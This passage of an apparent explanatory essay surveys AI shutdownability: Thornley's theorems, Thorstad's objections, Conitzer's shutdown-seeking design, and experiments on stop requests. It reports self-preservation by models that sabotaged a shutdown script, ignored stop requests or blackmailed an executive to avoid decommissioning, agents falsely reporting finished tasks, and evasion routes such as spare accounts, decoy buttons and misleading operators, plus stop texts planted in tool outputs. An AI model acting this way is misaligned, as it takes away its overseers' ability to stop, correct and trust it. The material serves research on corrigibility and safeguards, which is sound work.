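Thornley's first theorem is that an agent meeting all six conditions will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and to cause the press if it prefers to shut down. Suppose the chance of a press is 50% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to prevent the press. Under the third assumption, an agent has no preference about the interference itself, so one that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the press, which raises its chance of running from 50% to 90%.

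Thornley argues that useful agents will generally have a preference about the button. If most agents had none, the theorem would matter little. He imagines an agent that discovers facts and prefers more facts to fewer, whether its run is short or long. If a run can produce anywhere from 0 to 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can rank every pair of prospects, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers either the short run or the long one, which gives it a reason to interfere with whatever decides the length.

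An agent usually has to give something up to interfere with its shutdown, and Thornley shows that patient agents will sometimes do so. If the fact-finder would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, it would also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown before the second step. Patience makes an agent useful on long tasks, but a more patient agent will also give up more to prevent shutdown.

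### When a better stop strengthens the motive to avoid it

The following illustration is separate from Thornley's proofs and describes an imaginary agent that weighs only outcomes. Let *p* be the chance that someone will stop the agent, *V* the value that it would lose and *c* the cost of avoiding the stop. If avoidance always works, it pays when

p × V > c.

Suppose an agent loses V = 100 if it is stopped and c = 20 if it acts to avoid being stopped. At a 10% chance of a stop, it expects to lose 10, so it leaves the switch alone. Its operator then installs better monitoring, which raises the chance to 60%. The agent now expects to lose 60, so the better monitoring has given it a reason to avoid being stopped.

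An operator can prevent this by also making avoidance harder. If avoidance only lowers the chance of a stop from *p* to *q*, it is worthwhile to the agent when (p − q) × V > c. For example, if the operator bars the agent from opening accounts or creating credentials, and it then faces a 50% chance of a stop even when it tries to get away, avoidance gains it only 10, which is less than c. Operators can do this much more easily for agents that stay within managed infrastructure. An agent that needs to sign up for outside services to do its job will still have some means of avoidance.

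Training can also give an agent an aversion to interfering with a stop. This aversion acts like a penalty *k* added to c, so avoidance is worthwhile only when (p − q) × V > c + k. If k is 50 and avoidance always works, the agent that expects to lose 60 now needs to gain more than 70, so it leaves the switch alone. Such an agent violates the theorem's third assumption because it cares whether it has interfered.

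Thornley thinks training of this kind can be at most part of the solution. Trainers can punish an agent for blocking access to the button, but it might learn to avoid only that method. It could still build a decoy button, use misleading arguments to dissuade its operators or enlist another agent, and k might be zero for those methods. The aversion may also be strong enough to hold throughout training but too weak to hold when the agent meets an unusually good opportunity. At V = 200, the agent above would expect to lose 120, well over 70. He adds that nobody understands AI systems well enough to rule out either failure. He wrote this in 2024, but the argument doesn't depend much on the models of that year.

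### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that any of this shows that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. He objects to instrumental convergence because agents can have many goals at once. Staying active may help an agent achieve one goal without serving all of its goals together. Respect for what people want, for example, could count against staying active. Predicting what an agent will do requires knowing which goals it has, how much weight it gives each, and how it settles conflicts between them.

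Thorstad (2026) develops the point in a companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He accepts that training can produce unintended goals, as when an agent that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he doubts that such errors would become catastrophic in systems trained on a large part of human knowledge. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

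This conversation is weak evidence about what an agent would do with tools and a task. Claude Mythos 5 could presumably have explained what is wrong with spreading malware, but in July it kept attacking a stranger's GitHub project after someone told it that its targets were real. The more general argument is stronger, because usefulness alone doesn't determine what an agent will pursue.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) offers a partial reply in its discussion of the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who argued that randomly chosen desires would only bias agents toward certain choices, not guarantee them. But Gallow's analysis still finds a bias toward choices that leave more options open later, and staying active is such a choice. Even a small bias matters to an operator with many agents. If it led agents to avoid shutdown in 1% of runs, that would be about 12 of the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July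 evaluation.

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem describes only the unconditional preferences of an agent that nobody has asked to stop, and he adds a step at the start in which a human may request shutdown. His example is his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when Thorstad tells him to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a different preference once he has heard the command.

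An agent that is asked to stop learns that a person thinks something is wrong, so it should raise its estimate of the danger of continuing, and many agents would then prefer to shut down. The request also becomes part of what happened, so an agent that cares about people's wishes will see a difference between interfering with a shutdown button after that request and interfering with it when nobody has asked it to stop. Such an agent will no longer satisfy Thornley's third assumption.

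The point about learning from a request is essentially the off-switch game and has the same limits. An agent that is sure of its own judgment, or knows that its operator often errs, will learn little from the request. The point also doesn't refute the theorem, since an agent that decides it would rather shut down falls under the theorem's other half. The point about people's wishes does offer a way out, and Thornley had considered a similar one when he discussed training an aversion to interfering. He and Thorstad disagree mainly about how hard it is to produce such an agent. Thorstad argues that the aversion needs special training only if agents are otherwise inclined to cause catastrophes and ignore pleas to stop, and he sees no argument that they are. He gives his dog as an example of an agent that sometimes disobeys him but is no threat to his life.

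Timing is a bigger problem for this objection. In Thorstad's version, the request comes before the agent decides whether to interfere. An agent that opens spare accounts on its first day has received no request, so a preference that depends on a request has no effect yet. General respect for the operator's wishes could still restrain it, because most operators would object to hidden accounts. But then the agent needs something closer to full corrigibility, which includes preserving the operator's means of control before anyone asks.

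His last objection is that the arguments don't address whether agents would resist a request to stop when continuing would destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Such a catastrophe would badly set back most goals, so even an agent that prefers to keep going would often have good reason to stop. The experiments in which models avoided shutdown didn't involve catastrophes of this kind.

He also rejects a formal argument that might fill the gap. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider an agent in a situation unlike any from its training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function (a rule that scores each state of the world) that fits its training. If shutting down is the best choice under one of these functions, swapping the score for being off with the score for a state that the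 agent can keep returning to gives another function that fits the training equally well. Under this second function, a sufficiently patient agent prefers to keep running. With nine states that the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is best under at most one in ten of the functions.

Thorstad replies with the example of an unattended albino snake. Someone who has never come across one still knows not to steal it, because they have learned about theft in general, and language models also apply what they have learned to new cases. This seems right, and it makes the one-in-ten figure much less convincing for such models. But it doesn't show that the models have learned the right lesson about shutdown. Thornley's worry about strength also applies, since an agent might have learned to accept being stopped and still make an exception when the gain is large enough.

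None of these works answers Thorstad directly, and he makes a good case against inferring catastrophe from the existing theorems. But his case bears less on the everyday question of whether an operator can stop an agent that is about to delete the wrong database. Human extinction would set back nearly every goal an agent might have, while one company's data loss would set back few, so the agent's other goals give less protection in the everyday case. Thorstad doesn't expect critics of the view he opposes to deny that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations. An agent also has less to gain from resisting over a database, so it probably wouldn't go to much trouble to do so.

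### An AI that aims at its own shutdown

If an AI's wish to continue can make shutdown less reliable, a designer might give it a wish to stop instead. Conitzer's proposal builds on earlier work that takes this approach. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 design in which an agent receives a negative reward at every step and zero once it is off. Its best option is then to stop immediately, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

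To make such a system useful, Conitzer would make shutdown hard to reach and add a secondary goal, such as answering users' questions. He would put a second enclosure, as strong as its designers can make it, around the weak enclosure and its off switch. An AI that can't get out of the weak enclosure would pursue its secondary goal instead. For each ability that worries them, the designers would add an exit to the weak enclosure that an AI with that ability could easily open. If they fear manipulation, for instance, the exit could open when the AI solves a puzzle about what other people are thinking.

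Conitzer sketches a proof that developers who follow this plan would never create a dangerous AI. It rests on four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability there must be a lower level such that:

- (a) the lower level is enough to escape the inner enclosure;
- (b) developers will try out an AI that falls between the two levels, and finish evaluating it before they try anything stronger;
- (c) that AI will escape and press the switch immediately;
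- (d) the developers will then stop building stronger AI.

The proof takes only a few lines, and Conitzer's purpose is to show how much has to go right.

Assumption (a) requires designers to foresee every dangerous ability. The agents in the July attack on Hugging Face shared what they found, which suggests an ability that would be easy to miss. A group may be able to do things that none of its members could do when tested alone.

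For (b), abilities have to grow in small enough steps. In Palisade's replication tests, Claude models went from mostly failing to mostly succeeding within nine months. Anthropic released other models in between, so a careful developer might have caught the change, but only by testing each model before starting on the next.

Conitzer acknowledges that (c) is doubtful for current language models, because a prompt that sets a goal is only one influence on what a model does. If its training or a higher-ranking instruction tells it to complete every objective, it might put off the shutdown until it has finished the secondary task. Training could also go wrong more subtly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that learns to value steps toward shutdown for their own sake, and might then stay on indefinitely to keep taking them. Conitzer even considers an AI that first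 helps similar AIs shut down, reasoning that if it does so, others like it will probably do the same for it. He admits that this may sound fanciful.

An AI whose goal is to be shut down could also be dangerous if it can't reach the switch. By Thornley's theorem, an agent that prefers to be off will try to bring that about, possibly by harmful methods. It might misbehave so that its operators shut it down, or gather resources for a larger escape attempt. Conitzer would tell the AI to stop quickly and gracefully, but he acknowledges that this is hard to specify exactly.

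Assumption (d) depends on how developers respond to a shutdown. If they strengthened the inner enclosure a little each time and switched the AI back on, the safeguard would become pointless. OpenAI's quick return to its cyber evaluations in July is a discouraging sign.

Conitzer offers the design as an addition to other safeguards, and it might help even if some of the assumptions fail. If designers overlook a dangerous ability, the AI may still develop a different ability first that lets it reach the switch. But pressing the switch would not stop any scheduled jobs or other agents that the AI had already started as part of its secondary task.

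## How reliably trained agents stop when told to

Thornley's theorems and Conitzer's design concern agents that nobody has built yet, but anyone with access to a current model can test whether it stops when told to. The usual measure is the non-compliance rate, the share of test runs in which an agent doesn't stop after a stop request. It doesn't measure the other conditions of corrigibility, such as honesty toward the operator.

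### The math problems and the shutdown script

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and two colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models math problems, which each model fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a script to shut the model down. According to Thorstad's review of the experiment, a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

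In those runs, nobody had told the models to accept shutdown. When the user's message included that instruction, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4's rate stayed at 72%. Adding that the model should allow the shutdown even if it interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67%. The rate fell to 2% when the message gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

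Palisade also saw more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, as BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* notes. One might expect the opposite, since system prompts usually carry more weight. In BlueDot's one-week replication, OpenAI's o4-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in about 15% of 100 runs, against 23.4% in Palisade's much larger sample. That gap is about as large as chance alone would plausibly produce in 100 runs.

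Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-Preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt the experiment, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the math problems and couldn't tell which instruction took priority. They then varied the user's message and counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch the next problem.

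| What the user's message said about shutdown | Compliant runs out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown comes before all other instructions, and the model should keep fetching problems | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |

The last two messages also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs each. All three models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had submitted their answers. The BlueDot replication used similar instructions and found no sabotage in 100 runs of o4-mini.

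In the comments on the post, one reader objected that the result doesn't show the models missed the advantage of staying on, since they may have seen it and given more weight to an explicit instruction. In that case operators would need to write an explicit instruction against every harmful shortcut, which is impossible. Another pointed out that the second message in the table was hardly ambiguous, and that a student who has agreed to hand over their pen if someone comes for it wouldn't hide the pen. One of the researchers answered that the model was more like a player in an escape room who hears that taking the key will end the game and assumes this is part of the puzzle. In 89% of the runs in which Gemini disobeyed the second message, it considered whether the shutdown message was the real test.

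Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they think the experiment points more to a risk of accidents than to a model with its own agenda. A model that disables a shutdown script because it misunderstood still keeps running, so the distinction matters to an operator mostly afterward, since confusion is easier to fix than an agenda.

These experiments also tested an external stop, a script meant to shut the machine down whatever the model produced. But the script was badly placed, in a file the model could edit. Gemini, for example, tried to rename the file or remove its permission to run. Neither would have worked against a switch on another machine that the model couldn't access.

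### Stop requests in the middle of coding work

The best current measurements come from newer models. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) take a recording of an agent at work, cut it off at a random point, insert a stop request and ask a model what it does next. With the coding agent, they might cut the recording just after the agent started its third server and see whether the model's next output ends the work or starts a fourth.

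They wrote six requests:

- a plain "stop now";
- an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer;
- a production failure that needs the agent's resources;
- a scheduled shutdown;
- notice that the team has cancelled the task;
- a warning that the agent has used 95% of its budget for generating text, with an order to stop.

The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the software running the test to check the request's digital signature, which shows whether the trusted operator sent it. Checking was optional. A model failed the test if it postponed, refused or proposed more work.

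Biyani and colleagues tested seven models on 50 recordings from each of three collections. They tried all six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The collections are SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bug fixes in open-source software, Terminal-Bench 2, which has tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, and SWE-chat, which contains real sessions between developers and coding agents.

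| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 0.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

These rates are low, but operators with many agents would still notice them. If 1,200 agents were told to stop, about 43 would keep running at an average rate of 3.6%, and three or four would at GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 0.3%.

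The zeros are also less certain than they look. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below about 3/n. Each cell of the table is based on 3,000 tests, which suggests a limit of 0.1%. But the tests reuse the same 50 recordings, and responses to the same recording tend to be alike. If they were completely alike, the limit would be 3/50, or 6%. The real limit is somewhere in between, probably much nearer 0.1%.

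A model's overall rate can hide one type of request that it handles badly. On SWE-chat, Qwen continued after 18.2% of the plain requests to stop, and Kimi continued after 7.4% of the requests about a production failure. Telling the model that its task was cancelled worked best in all three collections. The budget warning sometimes backfired, as when Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

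Timing also mattered, but its effect differed by model. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's noncompliance rate fell from 21.6% near the start of a task to 2.9% near the end, mostly because it became less suspicious of the request. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1% as the task progressed. Some agents may be hardest to interrupt when they are nearly done, which is dangerous if the last step is to delete a database.

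Some agents kept working after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. These cases made up 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat, though there were fewer than 200 of them in 21,000 tests. Kimi, for example, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it to submit a finished fix. In 18.5% of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a slip than resistance.

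Most agents that failed to stop in the two benchmark collections did not object. Only 17% of the failures on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were explicit refusals or postponements. In most of the others, the model just issued its next command. An operator who relies on objections to identify agents that ignore a stop request would therefore miss most of them.

Biyani and colleagues measured how models respond to a request to stop, but did not test whether an agent can defeat an external stop. On the two benchmarks, they replayed old recordings and ran none of the commands the models proposed, so a reply choosing to stop doesn't prove that a process would have ended. The tests also couldn't detect an agent that prevents its operator from sending a request. They covered only goals given in the models' instructions, and an agent that picked up a harmful goal in training might behave differently.

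Events in July show that a good score is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when nobody has told it to stop. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, and Claude Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, attacked a stranger's GitHub project.

The models may also have realized that these were tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts scored about 0.95 or higher. Those from SWE-chat scored 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, so the request itself makes a conversation look more like a test. It isn't clear how suspecting a test affected the results. It might make models behave better, but in the math experiment it seems to have made Gemini less willing to shut down.

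### Requests that the operator did not send

Agents can also stop when they shouldn't. If a model stops on request, anyone who can get text in front of it may be able to stop it. Its operator wants it to obey genuine requests and ignore the rest, but the two may be worded identically.

Biyani and colleagues first ran their six requests without a signature or a named operator, in 300 tests per model on each benchmark. In a separate test, they hid the overseer's emergency halt in files and query results that the agent read during Terminal-Bench tasks, where the agent was supposed to ignore it and keep working.

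| Model (Terminal-Bench 2, no signature check) | Did not stop when asked | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Fable 5 failed to stop 0% of the time with the signature check and 23.0% without it. Much of this was probably justified caution about text of unknown origin, since it also stopped for only one planted request. Gemini stopped for nearly every request, whoever it came from. DeepSeek was fairly good at both stopping for real requests and ignoring planted ones, but it was the only model that did no better on Terminal-Bench with the check, where it failed to stop 8.5% of the time.

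The two columns aren't fully comparable because the first averages six requests, while the second uses only the overseer's order, which was the request that models disobeyed least when they received it directly. Other wordings might have fooled fewer agents. Each model faced only 32 tests, 20 of which involved code files.

The signature check may not account for all of the improvement. In the version with the check, the model was also told in advance who its trusted operator was, that a stop request might come and how to answer one. Few of the agents that called a request suspicious used the check, so the advance notice may account for much of the improvement. Operators could add this notice to their agents' instructions with very little effort.

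False stops also occur outside replayed recordings. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands, and some of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, fell for false identities and in some cases gave up partial control of their systems. The agent that shut itself down for a stranger using its owner's name had the same weakness. In several cases agents also reported finishing a task when the state of the system contradicted them.

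A false stop usually does less harm than a missed one, because the operator can restart the agent. It could do much more harm if the agent guards something. In July, for example, Hugging Face's language models searched logs that recorded what the intruders did. If a line of text could halt the model reading such logs, an attacker could disable part of the defense by getting that line logged. Ending a process from outside carries less of this risk, because an attacker would first have to steal the necessary credentials.

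### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

A defender who is up against a stranger's agent can't end its program and has no signing key that it would recognize. If blocking it fails, the defender has only text to work with, of the kind that Sechan Lee, Hyounghun Kim and Sangdon Park test with KillBench in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*

The tests run 550 harmful requests in eight categories, from harassment to collecting personal data, on four kinds of agent. One kind has been told by its attacker to ignore any stop signal, and another uses a model with its safety training removed. The stop signal always appears on the second web page the agent opens. Real agents might never visit a page that contains it, so the results give an upper limit on how well the method would work in practice.

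Some agents refuse a harmful request before they reach the text, and the text deserves no credit for that. Lee and colleagues therefore report

halt rate given exposure = share that halt on reading the text / (1 − share that refuse on their own).

If 40% of agents refused at the outset and 30% halted at the text, the rate would be 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%.

None of the four kinds of text tested stopped agents reliably. The texts were a direct command, a string of characters optimized by computer, a legal warning citing real statutes, and a passage developed by trial and error against several models. The probability that an agent halted depended heavily on the model driving it.

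Every text also halted legitimate agents, and the direct command halted them as readily as malicious ones. Lee and colleagues measure this harm by dividing the fall in legitimate agents' success by the share of malicious agents halted. If a text halted 30% of malicious agents and cut legitimate agents' success from 60% to 40%, the ratio would be 0.20 / 0.30 ≈ 0.67. Legitimate agents' success would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point for each percentage point of malicious agents halted.

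This method conflicts with the signature check. The more reliably agents obey only their own operators, the harder it is for a stranger to halt a malicious one with a command. The passage developed by trial and error is meant to avoid this problem by leading the model to conclude that its task is wrong, so the model doesn't have to accept the defender's authority. This works only on a model that would stop a task it judged wrong, and an attacker can choose one that wouldn't.

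### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Clearer instructions and signature checks help an agent respond well to a shutdown request, but they do little about an agent that acts beforehand to avoid being stopped. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) try to remove the motive for avoiding shutdown through training. Their method starts from a gap in theorems by Thornley, a member of the team. The theorems apply only to agents that prefer either running on or shutting down. The team trains agents to prefer better results among runs of the same length, but to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Such an agent picks a length at random and then does its best within it.

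Their test is a small grid on which an agent collects coins before its time runs out. In one example it can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press a button that delays shutdown and reach a coin worth 4. An agent rewarded for the value of its coins learns to press the button every time. Cullen and colleagues have the agent repeat the same grid 32 times and calculate the reward on each attempt as

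reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here *i* is the attempt number, *k* is the number of possible run lengths, *a* is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant below 1, such as 0.9. The coin's value is *c*, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so the best short run and the best long run start out equal.

Suppose the agent chose the long run on its first two attempts. On the third, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while choosing the short run multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. Alternating would earn it more reward, but it can't remember its earlier attempts, so its best strategy is to choose at random each time.

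The training worked on new grids. Agents were scored from 0, for always choosing the same run length, to 1, for splitting evenly between two lengths. Neutral agents trained with two standard methods scored 0.75 and 0.77, while agents trained with the ordinary reward scored 0. The neutral agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for their run length, by 11% and 18%. This surprised Cullen and colleagues, who suspect that random choices keep the agents from memorizing the training grids. A small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, answered multiple-choice questions about such grids and split its choices almost evenly, with 436 long runs and 564 short ones.

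This model then had the option of influencing a human overseer to reduce oversight. It did so on 47% of 100 questions, compared with 91% for a model trained with the ordinary reward. But 47% is close to the 50% expected from random choices, so training might only have made the model's choices more random.

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* addresses this doubt using two larger models. In each of 500 questions, the model could make an early shutdown less likely if it accepted a lower score for every possible run length. Doing so still raised its expected score, because long runs scored higher.

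| Model | Average chance of paying to influence shutdown, before and after training | Questions where paying was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

Llama began below 50% and moved further away from it, which randomness alone wouldn't explain. A fully neutral agent would never give anything up to influence shutdown, but these models would still do so in roughly a quarter of cases if they chose according to these probabilities. Llama also applied its training too broadly, becoming reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every run length.

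These are small models answering questions about scores, which is very different from an agent with a cloud account. Cullen and colleagues plan to test more capable agents on realistic computer tasks. They intend the training as a backstop, so that an agent that has picked up a harmful goal would still not resist being stopped. They expect it to hold up better than training in good values because a run's length is easy to observe and reward accurately, but nobody has tested this yet.

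### What the training costs

The method might make training take longer, because the agent has to repeat each situation many times. The grid agents became as useful as ordinary ones within the first tenth of their training, but Llama-3.2-3B took significantly longer than its ordinary counterpart to reach its best score. The later version of the paper describes the slowdown as small, but it compares the two larger models only with their own earlier performance, which doesn't show how much faster ordinary training would have been.

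Thorstad worries about the other drawback, which arises while the agent is working. He compares a neutral agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will either go to jail or not, and that he would be richer in both cases if he didn't pay. The tax dodger ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best for each run length but ignores that it could bring about a longer and more productive run.

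In the example with two coins, an ordinary agent always collects 4. A neutral agent that splits its choices evenly averages 3, a loss of 25%. If the second coin were worth 100, the ordinary agent would average 100 and the neutral agent 51. Thorstad is right that the number of coins lost can grow without limit, but the share lost can approach but not exceed one-half with two equally likely lengths, or four-fifths with five.

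Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the word's ordinary meaning. They rely on Thornley's argument that neutral agents would still be useful in realistic settings, because they would act roughly like a person certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying. Such a person could still work hard and plan ahead. By this argument, neutrality would mainly make agents less useful for tasks in which they have to keep themselves running. If the coding agent's cloud credit were about to expire, an ordinary agent might buy more to finish the tests, while a neutral one would not spend anything to stay on. The developer could buy the credit instead, which would be a minor nuisance with one agent and a larger one for a company with hundreds.

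Thorstad thinks developers shouldn't make such a sacrifice until someone shows that agents are likely to resist shutdown. The measurements support his view for current models. In each of the three collections, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 stopped in at least 99.7% of the tests with a signature check. The measurements support his view less for future agents with aims of their own, which Biyani and colleagues didn't test.

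Neutrality would also leave some of the operator's problems unsolved. According to a reply to a reader in the discussion of the later version, a neutral agent would still start other agents if they helped it at every run length, although copies of the agent would be neutral too and it wouldn't spend resources to hide them. But scheduled jobs and other ordinary programs would keep running, as they would under Conitzer's design.

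## Whether the two work as independent layers of defense

An operator can both train an agent to accept shutdown and keep an external way to stop it. The company with 200 customer-support agents could first send a stop request, then end the program of any agent that kept working. Engineers call this defense in depth, which means using several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The two safeguards give less protection together if they tend to fail in the same cases.

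### The chance that both fail

P(both fail) = P(external stop fails) × P(agent does not comply | external stop fails)

The second factor is how often the agent ignores requests when the stop has failed. If the stop fails 1% of the time and the agent ignores 2% of requests whether or not the stop works, both fail in 0.02% of cases (0.01 × 0.02).

Now suppose the stop sometimes fails because the agent has worked against it, for example by moving its work to an account the operator doesn't know about. An agent that has gone to this trouble will hardly stop on request. If it never complies in those cases and ignores 2% of requests in the rest, and *s* is the share of the stop's failures that the agent caused, then

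P(agent does not comply | external stop fails) = s + (1 − s) × 0.02.

| Share of stop failures the agent caused | Non-compliance when the stop fails | Both fail | Compared with independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.02% | Same |
| 10% | 12% | 0.12% | 6 times |
| 50% | 51% | 0.51% | 26 times |
| 90% | 90% | 0.90% | 45 times |

In the last row, the trained agent rescues the operator in only one of every ten cases in which the stop fails.

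The dependence also makes a switch's overall success rate misleading. Suppose the agent in the last row also ignores 2% of requests when the stop works. It then ignores about 2.9% of all requests, and the stop fails in 0.90 / 2.88 ≈ 31% of those cases. A stop that works 99% of the time overall would therefore fail nearly a third of the time when the agent has ignored a request, which is when the operator needs it.

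Existing tests of stop requests mostly don't measure the rate this formula needs, which is how often models refuse to stop after an external stop has failed. Biyani and colleagues found very low non-compliance in newer models, but they tested cases where no external stop had failed. The Palisade experiment with math problems comes closer, because its shutdown script was an external stop that the model could edit. When a model disabled the script after the user had told it to allow shutdown, as Grok 4 did in most such runs, it defeated both safeguards with one command.

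Current agents outside the laboratory probably cause only a small share of the failures. Perez found only two cases of a system resisting interruption among his 1,213 incidents. One was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the other was the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither looks much like an agent plotting to avoid shutdown. Perez also cites a test that used realistic, harmless situations, in which resisting shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehavior, at about 16%. But he repeats a warning that a more capable system might attempt only what it expects to get away with, in which case few recorded cases would be weak evidence that few had happened.

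### What can defeat both at once

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have long had to deal with common-cause failures, in which one event or condition defeats several safeguards together. Suppose two identical valves each fail 1% of the time, and 10% of those failures come from something that disables both, such as a bad batch of seals. Both valves fail together 0.1% of the time from the shared cause and only about 0.008% of the time by coincidence, so making each valve more resistant to ordinary wear would hardly reduce joint failures. Engineers instead find and remove shared causes, by giving each valve its own sensor and power supply or by buying the two from different manufacturers.

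Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. They check seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them and tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses, although they also differ a good deal. They cite an experiment in which several standard kinds of training, used together, still left a model with a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

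Their seven methods are all ways of training, adjusting or designing a model. They set aside outside controls such as monitoring, but consider them promising additions because such controls work so differently from the seven methods. This is a reason to expect an external stop and a corrigible disposition to overlap less than two kinds of training do.

Dung and Mai also argue that a method sharing few weaknesses with the others can be worth more than a more reliable method that shares many. In the example above, the trained agent ignores only 2% of ordinary requests, but there is still a 0.9% chance that both safeguards fail. With a second switch that failed 20% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, that chance would be 0.2%.

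A late alarm defeats both safeguards because an operator who hasn't noticed a problem neither asks the agent to stop nor uses the switch. The formula covers only cases where somebody tries to stop the agent. If operators miss 10% of problems, as in the earlier worked example, at least 10% of problems go unstopped however good the switch and the training are. An agent that only stops on request wouldn't help here, but a fully corrigible one would, because it tells the operator about mistakes and broken alarms.

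A compromised operator can also make both layers fail together. Somebody who steals the administrator's login can disable the switch and use the same login to tell the agent to disregard stop requests. A corrigible agent accepts correction from whoever it takes to be its operator, so it would obey the thief. On July 19, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool, which is uncomfortably close to this kind of theft. An operator could keep the key that signs stop requests apart from the credentials that work the switch, so that one theft wouldn't expose both.

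A capable agent with aims of its own could defeat both safeguards. It might open spare accounts early, then, when asked to stop, falsely confirm that it has. Perez describes an Anthropic study in which leading models, placed in a simulated company and threatened with decommissioning, blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The same motive led those models to reject the decision to shut them down and to attack the person behind it. The scenarios were artificial, and the models may have suspected a test, so the figures don't show how common such behavior is in ordinary use.

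Capability can also rise suddenly, which Dung and Mai list as a general condition for failure. If an operator tested a switch and a stop request on last year's model, those tests give no evidence that either will work on the new one.

People may also rely on AI to check the safeguards. If the same model family writes the monitoring software, reviews the transcripts and judges whether the training worked, one blind spot could affect all three. According to Perez, Anthropic's framework for managing severe risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, accounts for the possibility that AI systems do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments while being good at hiding evidence. Using models from different companies doesn't fully solve this. When Perez rechecked 24 incidents that his two models had classified the same way, he changed the classification of five. He had picked hard cases, so the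 error rate over all the incidents is probably lower.

Budget pressure is a more ordinary reason both layers could fail together. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up to make a system safe, including lost performance. A company racing a competitor may cut both the staff who practice emergency shutdowns and the extra corrigibility training to save money.

### What each one supplies

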